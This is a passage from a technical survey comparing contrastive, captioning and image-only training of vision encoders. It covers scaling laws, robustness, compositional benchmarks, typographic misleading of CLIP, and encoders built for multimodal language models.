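Averaged over five segmentation datasets, machine-written captions helped far more on web images than on COCO, where people had already written descriptive captions. With the original text, training on about 118,000 COCO images scored five points higher than training on 10 million web images, so caption quality had a large effect. But DINOv2 stayed frozen, so the experiment shows how caption quality affects the link between words and images and gives little evidence about its effect on visual features. OpenVision 2 does train its image encoders on machine-written captions, but it changed several other things at the same time.

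### Scaling laws

The gains from more data follow a regular pattern in contrastive training. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trained CLIP models on up to two billion public image-text pairs and found power laws for zero-shot classification, retrieval, linear probes and fine-tuning. In its simplest form, a power law for the error $E$ is

$$E = c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

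where $N$ is the amount of training, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies the error by the same factor. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, ten times as much training would cut an error of 30% to 24%, and another factor of ten would cut it to 19%. Gains in percentage points shrink, although the relative improvement stays the same.

The constants in a scaling law depend on the training data. OpenAI's CLIP models and the openly trained ones followed different scaling curves, despite identical architectures and similar training recipes. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* attributes the difference largely to the training data. Predicting a model's score therefore requires knowing both the size and the source of its dataset.

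### Robustness comes mostly from the images

The source of the data also appears to explain one of CLIP's best-known strengths, its robustness. Models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, while CLIP loses about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause using a measure called effective robustness:

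$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve, fitted to ordinary ImageNet models, that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its ImageNet accuracy. If a model reaches 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, where the curve predicts 63%, its effective robustness is 6 points. Subtracting the predicted accuracy is necessary because more accurate models usually do better on shifted tests too. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone cannot be the cause.

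To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos. They trained a ResNet-50 CLIP on the photos with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photos with their labels. Both models followed the same trend on shifted tests and were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting CLIP training from OpenAI's trained text encoder did not make the model more robust.

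The experiment also supports what Santurkar and colleagues found about varying captions. CLIP reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the Flickr text, but 50.5% when every caption was a fixed phrase containing the class name. The Flickr text already included the class name for 94% of the photos, so the words around it must have caused much of the gap.

The second experiment started from data known to make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 trained with SimCLR on 15 million YFCC images without text. They fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for CLIP trained on all the images and texts, and had similar effective robustness. Neither varying the phrases used for zero-shot classification nor training contrastively on ImageNet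 images made any real difference to robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that diverse training images cause CLIP's robustness, and that language helps only indirectly, by making such images easy to collect without consistent labels. The evidence against a direct effect of language is strong for ImageNet photos but weaker for YFCC, because the classifier's labels there came from the captions. All these models were much less accurate than the best CLIP model, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of the robustness as an open question.

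A later experiment supports the finding of Fang and colleagues with more accurate models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a ViT-B/16 with CLIP and another with DINO on the same 10 million web images. DINO uses no text and trains an encoder to give matching outputs for different crops of the same photo. With a linear probe, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Language had a large effect on some finer distinctions. CLIP led by 20.6 points on car models and 9.3 on bird species, though DINO led by two points on flowers.

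### Can images alone catch up?

SimCLR's flat curve supported the claim that a caption can be worth more than any number of images, but the curve covered only one method and at most 2 million images. The appendix of Santurkar and colleagues contains a counterexample. BYOL, another image-only method, was trained on 100 million images for 1,000 passes, and a CLIP model was trained on 2 million YFCC pairs for 100 passes. On the 11 datasets listed for both, BYOL averaged 66.1 and CLIP averaged 63.3. Image-only training did overtake training with captions, but it used 50 times as many images, so captions were still much more efficient per image.

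*DINOv2* (2023) reported image-only features that matched those of text-trained models on a wide range of vision tests without fine-tuning. It credits a better training recipe, larger models and a larger curated dataset, among other things. But DINOv2 remained much weaker than CLIP when used in multimodal language models, especially on questions about text and charts.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the missing captions or the different data caused that weakness. They trained DINOv2 models, which they call Web-DINO, on two billion web images and CLIP models on the same images with their texts. Both types of model had between one and seven billion weights. They then froze each encoder, trained a language model on top of it, and averaged the scores on 16 sets of questions about images.

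CLIP's scores largely stopped improving beyond three billion weights, while Web-DINO's kept rising and passed CLIP's average at five billion. Longer training also helped. With seven billion weights, Web-DINO beat CLIP on average after the same number of examples, and after eight billion examples it caught up on text and charts. Web-DINO needed varied images, since models trained only on ImageNet scored lower and did not improve as they grew. MAE, another image-only method, also improved steadily with size on the two billion web images, so the trend isn't specific to DINOv2.

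Fan and colleagues also compared the largest Web-DINO with released encoders.

| Encoder | Training examples | ImageNet linear probe | Questions about images | Text and charts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45 billion | 86.5 | 55.4 | 39.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 45 billion | 87.5 | 56.3 | 42.1 |
| MetaCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 12.8 billion | 86.4 | 54.8 | 37.3 |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 billion | 86.0 | 47.9 | 21.2 |
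| Web-DINO, 7 billion weights | 8 billion | 86.5 | 55.2 | 39.4 |

In this test, DINOv2 took images 518 pixels wide, while the other models took images 224 pixels wide. Web-DINO nearly matched the SigLIP models with less than a fifth of their training examples, but it has about 17 times as many weights. Smaller encoders trained only on images can still do much worse than contrastive ones on some tests. In Brown and colleagues' matched comparison of encoders with 400 million weights, the image-only encoder did slightly better than the contrastive one on questions about images but far worse on the ImageNet probe.

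Choosing which images to train on can replace some of the growth in size. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained encoders with two billion weights on two billion examples each, repeating images where necessary.

| Training data | Questions about images | Text and charts only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images and their texts | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, only images that contain text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
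| Web-DINO, only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The smallest selection, about 26 million images, gave the best average score, but it lowered the score on general questions by 2.1 points, and its images closely resemble those in the chart and document tests. Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the filtered images, so the table shows how much image selection matters for Web-DINO, but not which objective would work better on the selected data.

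Language also influenced this image-only training indirectly. The two billion images came from the MetaCLIP dataset, whose image-text pairs were selected by their texts, and a vision-language model picked out the charts and documents. The results therefore show that, at least for very large encoders, enough images can make up for the lack of captions in training, but they don't show that images collected without using any text would work as well.

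## Word order, attributes, printed text and fine detail in the learned features

Two image encoders with the same classification score can represent different information about a photo. One might represent which object is red and which is blue, or what a sign says, while the other represents little more than what the objects are. Several benchmarks test for such differences, though some measure the text side of a model more than its image features.

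### Swapped words

Contrastive batches rarely reward a model for representing word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, using a benchmark called ARO (attribution, relation and order). One relation item pairs a photo of a grazing horse with two captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The model passes if it scores the first caption higher. Attribute items swap adjectives, so a photo of a crouched cat by an open door also has a caption about an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing scores 50% on both kinds. Order items offer a caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing scores 20%.

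CLIP scored only 62% on attributes, a weakness that ordinary retrieval tests had not revealed. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in such tests, or cut each photo into nine patches and rearranged them, most models matched photos and captions almost as well as before.

Tschannen and colleagues tested their matched models on ARO. The captioning models choose the candidate caption with the highest probability given the photo.

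| Model (ViT-B/16) | Attributes | Relations | Order, Flickr30k | Order, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrained CLIP | 53.2 | 39.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Cap | 88.9 | 86.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| CapPa | 85.7 | 86.7 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Cap trained without images | 83.7 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 98.7 |

Captioning's large apparent lead is mostly not evidence of better visual features. The last row shows a decoder that never receives any image information, so it is just a language model for web captions, yet it came within 5.2 points of Cap on attributes and within half a point on the other three tests.

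Bayes' rule shows why. For a photo $I$, its correct caption $T$ and a wrong caption $T'$,

$$\log\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T'\mid I)}=\log\frac{p(T)}{p(T')}+\log\frac{p(I\mid T)}{p(I\mid T')}$$

The first term on the right depends only on language, and the second depends on the photo. Descriptions of grass eating a horse are very rare in English text, so the first term usually determines which caption the model chooses. If the correct caption were a hundred times as common as the swapped one, a captioning model would choose it unless the evidence from the photo favoured the swapped one by more than a hundred to one. This preference for common texts hurt captioning models in zero-shot classification, but on ARO it favours the right answer.

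### SugarCrepe

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that several benchmarks are flawed because a model can do well on them without seeing the image. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, at least one of two text-only models, one scoring plausibility and the other grammar, beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

For their own benchmark, they had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions for COCO photos and removed by hand any that still fitted the photo. They then discarded items until neither text-only model favoured the correct captions overall. In one item, "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" becomes "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". Other wrong captions replace a word or add a detail. People answer about 99% of the items correctly.

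| Model | Replace | Swap | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrained CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 82.0 | 63.2 | 81.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G/14 | 86.5 | 68.6 | 88.4 |
| NegCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.4 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| Cap, ViT-B/16 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 98.9 |
| CapPa, ViT-B/16 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 99.1 |

On swapped captions, Cap scored 84.0% and the matched contrastive model scored 63.2%. Cap also beat a much larger contrastive model. Parallel prediction, the part of CapPa closest to text-unmasking, made almost no difference. The matched contrastive model did better only when the wrong caption replaced one object with another (94.1% against 91.1% for Cap), which a model can detect without representing how the words fit together.

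Caption length inflates captioning models' scores for detecting added details. These models multiply the probabilities of all the words, so a longer caption usually gets a lower probability whatever the photo shows, and a caption with an added detail is nearly always longer. Balancing the captions for plausibility and grammar does not remove this difference in length. Swapped captions are about as long as the originals, so they make a fairer test.

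Even on SugarCrepe, some of Cap's lead may come from language alone. The two text-only models score about 50% because Hsieh and colleagues used those same models to select the items. A decoder trained on a billion web captions might still find clues in the wording, and Tschannen and colleagues did not include their image-blind decoder in their SugarCrepe results.

Contrastive training can teach some sensitivity to word order if the batch includes reordered captions as extra negatives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP this way to make NegCLIP. But the benefit is smaller than older benchmarks suggested. When Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with swapped captions as negatives, it scored 94.5% on swaps generated by the older benchmarks' rules, against 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the swaps in the SugarCrepe benchmark, the scores were 76.2% and 70.8%. They concluded that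 the model had mostly learned to detect badly formed captions.

### What CLIP's image vector contains

ARO and SugarCrepe test the whole model. CLIP's score for a caption depends on the image vector, the text vector and how the two line up, so choosing the wrong caption does not show that the image encoder missed anything. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, therefore tested the image and text vectors separately.

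One study used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each kind of object, a linear classifier was trained on CLIP's frozen image vectors to predict the object's colour from eight options. The test images contained combinations of colour and shape that were absent from the training images. The classifier for cubes has to identify the cube's colour, so detecting that the scene contains something red and something blue is not enough.

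The classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were right 96% of the time, where guessing would give 12%. Classifiers trained on the vectors of a control encoder, which had learned to detect which colours were present without linking them to objects, were right only 66% of the time. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On scenes of animals with varied attributes and positions, the classifiers were right 95% of the time, but CLIP chose the right caption exactly 50% of the time.

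In another experiment, every image contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere. The red sphere added no new colour or shape, so a list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without it. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance.

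A simplified model shows how a vector can contain information that CLIP's score ignores. Suppose the image vector is $c_I+b_I$, where $c_I$ records which colours and shapes are present and $b_I$ records how they combine. Suppose the text vector is $c_T+b_T$ for the correct caption and $c_T-b_T$ for the swapped one. If the $c$ parts are at right angles to the $b$ parts, the score is

$$s = c_I\cdot c_T \pm b_I\cdot b_T$$

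with a plus for the correct caption and a minus for the swapped one. If $b_I$ and $b_T$ point in unrelated directions, their product is close to zero and the captions score the same. Koishigarina and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch. The weights that their classifiers learned for image vectors and for text vectors had a cosine of only 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the dataset.

Researchers then froze CLIP and trained a single matrix to transform its text vectors, using swapped captions as extra negatives. The matrix has about 590,000 weights, compared with CLIP's 428 million. It raised accuracy on scenes of simple shapes from 58% to 95%. The gain was smaller on photographs, where a matrix trained on COCO raised a ViT-B/32 from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Poor alignment between image and text vectors therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of CLIP's failure on these tests.

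Koishigarina and colleagues probed only CLIP, so their results do not show which objective puts more of this information into the image features. Tschannen and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they also trained a new decoder on frozen features from both kinds of encoder. On GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs, CapPa scored 55.7% and the retrained CLIP 54.8% with a ViT-B/16, and 58.3% and 55.3% with a ViT-L/14. GQA and SugarCrepe use different scales, but these leads are much smaller than the twenty-point lead on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Most of captioning's advantage in handling word order therefore seems to come from its text side, which researchers discard when they want only the features.

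### Printed words

If a caption repeats a word printed on a poster, a model can easily match the caption with the image by recognising that word, much like the handwritten digits in Bleeker and colleagues' shortcut experiment. CLIP learned to recognise printed words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP's neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's output, and found some that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photos of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to images of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "banana" and "lemon".

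Text in an image can easily mislead CLIP. When Goh and colleagues printed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, said that an attacker needs only pen and paper. In an example shown by the technology news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

Later models have the same weakness. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% in accuracy on SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with misleading text.

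Information about the object remains in the network even when printed text misleads the model. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of misleading text to specific attention heads in the second half of CLIP's image encoder. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer layer that move information between vectors, and these heads move information about printed text into the whole-image vector. Switching them off improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22% and lowered it on ordinary images by less than 1%. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, located such heads without labelled data and reported improvements of up to 46.9%, with losses of at most 1% on ordinary images.

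Other training objectives besides the contrastive one produce this ability. Goh and colleagues examined an earlier version of CLIP trained to predict text, and its features seemed to them much the same. In the matched comparisons, captioning encoders did better than contrastive ones on images of text.

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same ten million images and used each as the vision encoder in the same multimodal language model. The model answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly with CLIP and 40.0% with DINO. On general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, average scores with the two encoders differed by at most 0.3 points.

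Image pairs that CLIP placed close together and DINO placed far apart tended to share a kind of object or a printed word, while pairs that only DINO placed close together tended to share colours or style. The form of text training made little difference to the average score on all the questions. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's lowered it from 41.4% to 40.8%, and using a pretrained language model as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%.

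### Word meaning from images alone

These results suggested that an encoder needs paired text to learn what printed words mean. In October 2026, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found that two encoders had learned this without any. They printed 1,481 words and names, along with 80 invented words, on the same 96 background photos. For each image they made a control in which a textured patch replaces the lettering. With $f$ as the encoder, $x_s$ as a background, $x_s\oplus w$ as the background with word $w$ and $x_s\oplus\tilde w_s$ as its control, the vector for the word is

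$$\hat\tau_w=\frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\right]$$

They then subtracted the average over all the words. If an encoder represents meaning, the vector for "germany" should have "berlin" among its ten nearest neighbours. The next table gives the percentage of countries whose nearest neighbours include their capital, and the equivalent percentage for synonyms. The last column gives the percentage of printed names, such as "tiger", whose ten nearest classes of photos, out of 1,000, include the thing named.

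| Encoder | Pretraining | Capitals | Synonyms | Photos of the named thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | images only | 60.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |
| DINOv3-H | images only | 60.0 | 6.0 | 64.5 |
| DINOv2-G | images only | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Web-DINO-1B | images only | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| CLIP-B | images and text | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.5 |
| SigLIP2-B | images and text | 18.3 | 6.0 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B | none | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

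The two largest DINOv3 models did at least as well as CLIP-B on capitals and linked printed names to photographs of the things named. All the image encoders were weak on synonyms, while text encoders given the same words as ordinary text found 69% to 74% of them.

Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that the meanings came from the training images, though they consider the question unresolved. DINOv3's images come mostly from public Instagram posts, where a word can appear beside the thing it names or beside related words.

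Whether an encoder was trained with text predicts these scores poorly. DINOv2, Web-DINO and DINOv3 all learned from images alone, but only DINOv3 shows the effect, and the two encoders trained on image-text pairs differ by nearly 37 points on capitals. Size alone does not explain the pattern either, since DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B have a billion weights or more and do not show the effect. The images and training recipes also differ, so we cannot tell from the study which of these matters most. But it shows that an image-only objective can teach an encoder some word meanings, which makes the images a plausible cause. This is compatible with an earlier result from Fan and colleagues, in which Web-DINO scored higher on questions about text and charts when trained only on images that contain text.

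Gjølbye and colleagues also tested what captions add by fine-tuning the image-only encoders on captioned photos that contained no visible text. With only four backgrounds per word, DINOv3-H's synonym score rose from about 2% to 11%, although its score on capitals fell. The other encoders' scores hardly changed. Captions may have made word meanings that DINOv3-H had already learned easier to detect, but the experiment does not rule out that the encoder learned new ones.

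### Classes that look alike

Tschannen and colleagues measured captioning's lead on fine-grained classes with attention probes on frozen features, so that lead is easier to attribute to the image encoder.

| Dataset | Retrained CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Cap, ViT-B/16 | CapPa, ViT-B/16 | Retrained CLIP, ViT-L/14 | CapPa, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 77.9 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| flowers | 89.5 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
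| birds | 78.1 | 76.3 | 54.2 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| pets | 91.2 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| cars | 91.6 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| food | 92.1 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

With a ViT-L/14, CapPa leads by 1.2 points on average. This may be because a captioning model has to favour "beagle" over every other word in its vocabulary, while a contrastive model has to separate beagles from other breeds only when a batch contains both. The lead is larger when labels are scarce, as in the ten-shot scores on pets and cars.

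Whether an encoder learns from text at all can matter far more than whether it learns by captioning or contrastive training. On car models, CLIP's lead over DINO in Liu and colleagues' experiment was more than ten times CapPa's lead over the retrained CLIP in the table, although the two studies used different probes and amounts of data. But on flowers, DINO beat CLIP. Captioning's lead over contrastive training is also largest on flowers, so contrastive training may be a poor way to learn what distinguishes them.

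Multimodal language models can fail to use fine detail that their visual features contain. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) turned four classification datasets, including flowers and pets, into five-option multiple-choice questions. Molmo, a multimodal language model, averaged 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder reached 86.7% through zero-shot classification. Qwen2-VL, the best model tested, scored 4.6 points below its own encoder. Replacing CLIP with a stronger contrastive encoder raised the fine-grained score by 4.5 points but the score on general questions by only 1.2. General benchmarks can therefore miss differences between encoders that matter for naming species or products.

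### Positions and crowded scenes

There is less evidence on how well the features record where things are. In Koishigarina and colleagues' experiment with coloured objects, the accuracy of classifiers on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, while classifiers on CLIP's text vectors stayed above 80%. Apparently, a single image vector does not separate many objects well. The region vectors might do better, but the experiment did not test them.

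Captioning models handle descriptions of position better than contrastive models do. When SugarCrepe's wrong caption changes a relation, Cap scores 85.2% and the retrained CLIP 67.1%. For a photo of a fire hydrant "next to a bush", OpenAI's CLIP scored a caption that put the hydrant "far from a bush" above the correct one, and CapPa did not. These scores again depend on how each model processes text as well as on its visual features.

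Results for the image encoders alone are mixed. Captioning beat contrastive training on Brown and colleagues' vision-centric questions, but those encoders had continued to train with the language model. In Musinguzi and colleagues' chest X-ray tests, captioning ranked between CLIP's loss and the sigmoid loss at locating abnormalities. ICMLM's attention weights fall on the right region for many words, so its text side can locate the object, but the weights don't measure how precisely the features record its position. None of these studies probes the region vectors of matched contrastive, captioning and text-unmasking encoders for position.

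## Captioning and combined losses in encoders for multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about images as well as text. In the usual design, an image encoder turns a photo into a grid of vectors, one for each region. For example, a photo of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, becomes 576 vectors. A small network called the connector then converts each vector to the length of the language model's token vectors. The language model processes the converted vectors, followed by the question, and writes the answer token by token. The connector often has only two layers, so it can do little more than convert the encoder's features into a form the language model can use.

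### What a language model needs from an encoder

A multimodal language model usually doesn't use the pooled vector that contrastive training compares with captions. To answer a question about the colour of the dog's collar in the beach photo, it needs the region vectors to contain that detail, although few contrastive batches include a caption that makes the collar useful for matching. But the details can be harder to extract than a linear probe would allow, because a language model has many layers for combining them and a linear probe has only one.

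In *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*, Fini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) tested their own encoder, AIMv2, and several released encoders by fitting an attention probe to each frozen encoder, then training a connector and an 8-billion-parameter language model on top of it.

| Encoder | ImageNet, attention probe | General questions | Questions about text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
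| CLIP, ViT-L | 85.7 | 78.0 | 47.5 |
| SigLIP, ViT-L | 86.5 | 76.9 | 44.1 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 87.2 | 76.7 | 15.1 |
| AIMv2, ViT-L | 86.6 | 79.7 | 53.6 |

DINOv2, which was trained without text and is the largest of the four, had the best ImageNet score but could hardly read text in images. These encoders differ in training data, size and image resolution, so the table is more useful for choosing an encoder than for judging a training objective.

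### CoCa: matching and captioning in one pass

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CoCa*, trained one model with both CLIP's contrastive loss and a left-to-right captioning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{con}} + 2\,L_{\text{cap}}$$

The contrastive loss needs a vector for the text alone, but a captioning decoder mixes in information from the image. Yu and colleagues therefore split the decoder in two. The lower half processes only the caption and produces the text vector for matching, while the upper half adds cross-attention to the image and predicts the words. One pass through the decoder is enough to compute both losses. On the image side, attention layers produce 256 vectors for the decoder and one for the contrastive loss.

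They also trained a small version, with a ViT-B encoder, on each loss separately.

| Training loss | Zero-shot ImageNet | Questions about images | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrastive | 70.7 | 59.2 | 1.00 |
| captioning | – | 68.9 | 1.17 |
| both | 71.6 | 69.0 | 1.18 |

Captioning accounted for nearly all of the combined model's gain in question answering over the contrastive model, and it also slightly improved zero-shot accuracy. Adding the contrastive loss to a captioning model made zero-shot classification possible with about 1% more computation. But the question-answering scores don't measure the image features alone. The models with a captioning loss answered through their trained decoder, while the contrastive model had no layers that combine image and question until the researchers added some. The batch of 4,096 was also small for contrastive training.

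In another test, giving the decoder one pooled vector instead of all the region vectors lowered question answering from 69.0 to 64.4 and zero-shot accuracy from 71.5% to 69.3%. The full-size CoCa reached 86.3% zero-shot, but half of each training batch consisted of images with category labels rewritten as text, so the two losses are not the only reason for that score.

### SigLIP 2: four kinds of training

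*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss of the original SigLIP and adds three other kinds of training. In one, a decoder attached to the region vectors writes the caption, predicts the box that fits a description, and describes the contents of a given box. An automatic detector supplied the boxes. For half of the captions, the decoder uses CapPa's parallel prediction, a form of text-unmasking.

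Self-distillation trains the encoder to produce, from a small crop, the same output as a teacher that processes the whole image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the encoder's own. Masked prediction hides half of the patches and trains the encoder to reproduce the teacher's vectors for them. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{sigmoid}} + L_{\text{decoder}} + \gamma\left(L_{\text{distill}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{mask}}\right)$$

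To save computation and memory, $\gamma$ stays at zero for the first 80% of training. After that it is between 0.25 and 1, depending on the encoder's size.

With an encoder of about 400 million weights, SigLIP 2 reached 83.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with SigLIP's 82.2%. Segmentation of PASCAL images from frozen features improved more, from 72.0 to 77.1. SigLIP 2 also used a different mixture of languages and new data filters, so these gains can't be attributed to any single loss.

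One test nearly isolates the effect of the box tasks. Tschannen and colleagues trained a new decoder on frozen region vectors to find the object that a phrase describes, such as "the dog on the left". The scores are the percentage of predicted boxes that overlap the true box by at least half. All the encoders are ViT-L with 256 region vectors.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
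| Cap | captions | 60.6 |
| CapPa | captions, mostly by parallel prediction | 64.2 |
| CLIP | matching | 65.2 |
| SigLIP | matching, sigmoid loss | 67.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | matching, captions, boxes and image-only losses | 86.0 |
| LocCa | captions and boxes | 88.3 |

LocCa scored highest without a contrastive or image-only loss, so the box tasks probably explain most of SigLIP 2's lead over SigLIP. Encoders trained only to write captions located objects no better than those trained on matching. Tschannen and colleagues suspect that LocCa outscored SigLIP 2 because its training data was only in English.

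Researchers agree less about how much SigLIP 2 helps a language model. Its developers attached frozen encoders to a language model with 2 billion weights and found that SigLIP 2 clearly beat SigLIP at every size and resolution they tried. However, Maniadis Metaxas and colleagues cite evidence that the two perform almost equally well after training in LLaVA, a standard recipe for multimodal language models. They attribute this to the form of captioning in SigLIP 2, and argue that the language model used as a decoder must already be able to process images.

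*Let ViT Speak* reports scores from a third group for frozen ViT-L encoders paired with a small language model. SigLIP 2 averaged 58.7 over 14 benchmarks and SigLIP 56.9, but these averages hide a much larger difference on text in photographs, where SigLIP 2 scored 50.3 and SigLIP 36.0. On scanned documents, SigLIP 2 scored lower than SigLIP (45.1 against 47.3).

Combining losses can also hurt performance. In Musinguzi and colleagues' chest X-ray study, adding global contrastive training to local contrastive training lowered the score for questions about a single image from 28.55 to 25.49, although it slightly helped with questions comparing two images.

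### OpenVision 2: removing the contrastive loss

OpenVision used two captions per image, the web text and a machine-written description. A text encoder processed both for a contrastive loss, and a decoder wrote the description from the image and the web text. *OpenVision 2* drops the text encoder and the contrastive loss, and its decoder writes the description from the image alone.

The table compares the two versions in LLaVA-1.5. The images are 224 pixels wide for the ViT-L/14 and 384 pixels wide for the larger encoder, which has 400 million weights.

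| Measure | OpenVision, ViT-L/14 | OpenVision 2, ViT-L/14 | OpenVision, 400 million | OpenVision 2, 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training time (hours) | 83 | 57 | 241 | 121 |
| memory per chip (GB) | 24.5 | 13.8 | 27.4 | 14.5 |
| text in images | 57.7 | 59.0 | 62.4 | 64.3 |
| charts | 13.9 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| science questions | 73.6 | 76.5 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| general questions (GQA) | 62.9 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 63.5 |

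Removing the contrastive loss halved the training time of the larger encoder and lowered scores only slightly, if at all, on most tests. It also freed memory, which allowed batches four times as large for the ViT-L/14 and made it practical to train an encoder with a billion weights.

Hiding most of the region vectors from the decoder saves some computation and changes the features. In a separate test, a model whose decoder received all the vectors scored 53.8 on text in images, and one whose decoder received 35% of them scored 56.9. This 3.1-point gain is larger than OpenVision 2's lead over OpenVision, so the contrastive loss may have contributed something that masking and improved captions made up for.

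The training captions had an even larger effect. The same caption-only recipe scored 51.8 on text in images when trained on original web text and 56.5 when trained on machine-written descriptions. On SEED-Bench, a general benchmark, the score rose from 58.6 to 67.8. A caption-only encoder trained on good descriptions can therefore easily beat a contrastive one trained on web text because of its captions rather than its objective.

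### AIMv2 and OpenVision 3: reconstructing the image as well

AIMv2 learns from captions and from the image itself. Its decoder receives the region vectors followed by the caption's tokens. It predicts each patch of pixels from the earlier ones and then each word from the image and the earlier words. With $L_{\text{text}}$ as the captioning loss, the total is

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{image}}$$

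where $L_{\text{image}}$ is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. Predicting patches would be trivial if the encoder had already mixed information from later patches into earlier ones. AIMv2 therefore uses prefix attention during pretraining, in which a random number of leading patches exchange information freely and each later patch can use only those before it. Once pretraining is over, all patches can exchange information.

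Fini and colleagues ran a matched comparison with ViT-L encoders, all trained on the same 2 billion image-text pairs.

| Training | ImageNet, attention probe | General questions | Text in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| patches only | 72.0 | 65.4 | 12.7 |
| CLIP, batch of 16,000 | 85.2 | 74.8 | 26.3 |
| CapPa | 84.7 | 75.1 | 30.6 |
| captions, ordinary attention | 85.1 | 76.2 | 34.4 |
| captions, prefix attention | 85.4 | 76.8 | 36.5 |
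| captions and patches, prefix attention | 85.6 | 76.9 | 37.5 |

AIMv2 led CLIP by 11.2 points on text in images. Replacing matching with captioning accounts for 8.1 of those points, prefix attention for 2.1 and the pixel loss for 1.0. On ImageNet, all the encoders that learned from text scored within a point of each other. CapPa did worse than plain captioning, as Brown and colleagues also found.

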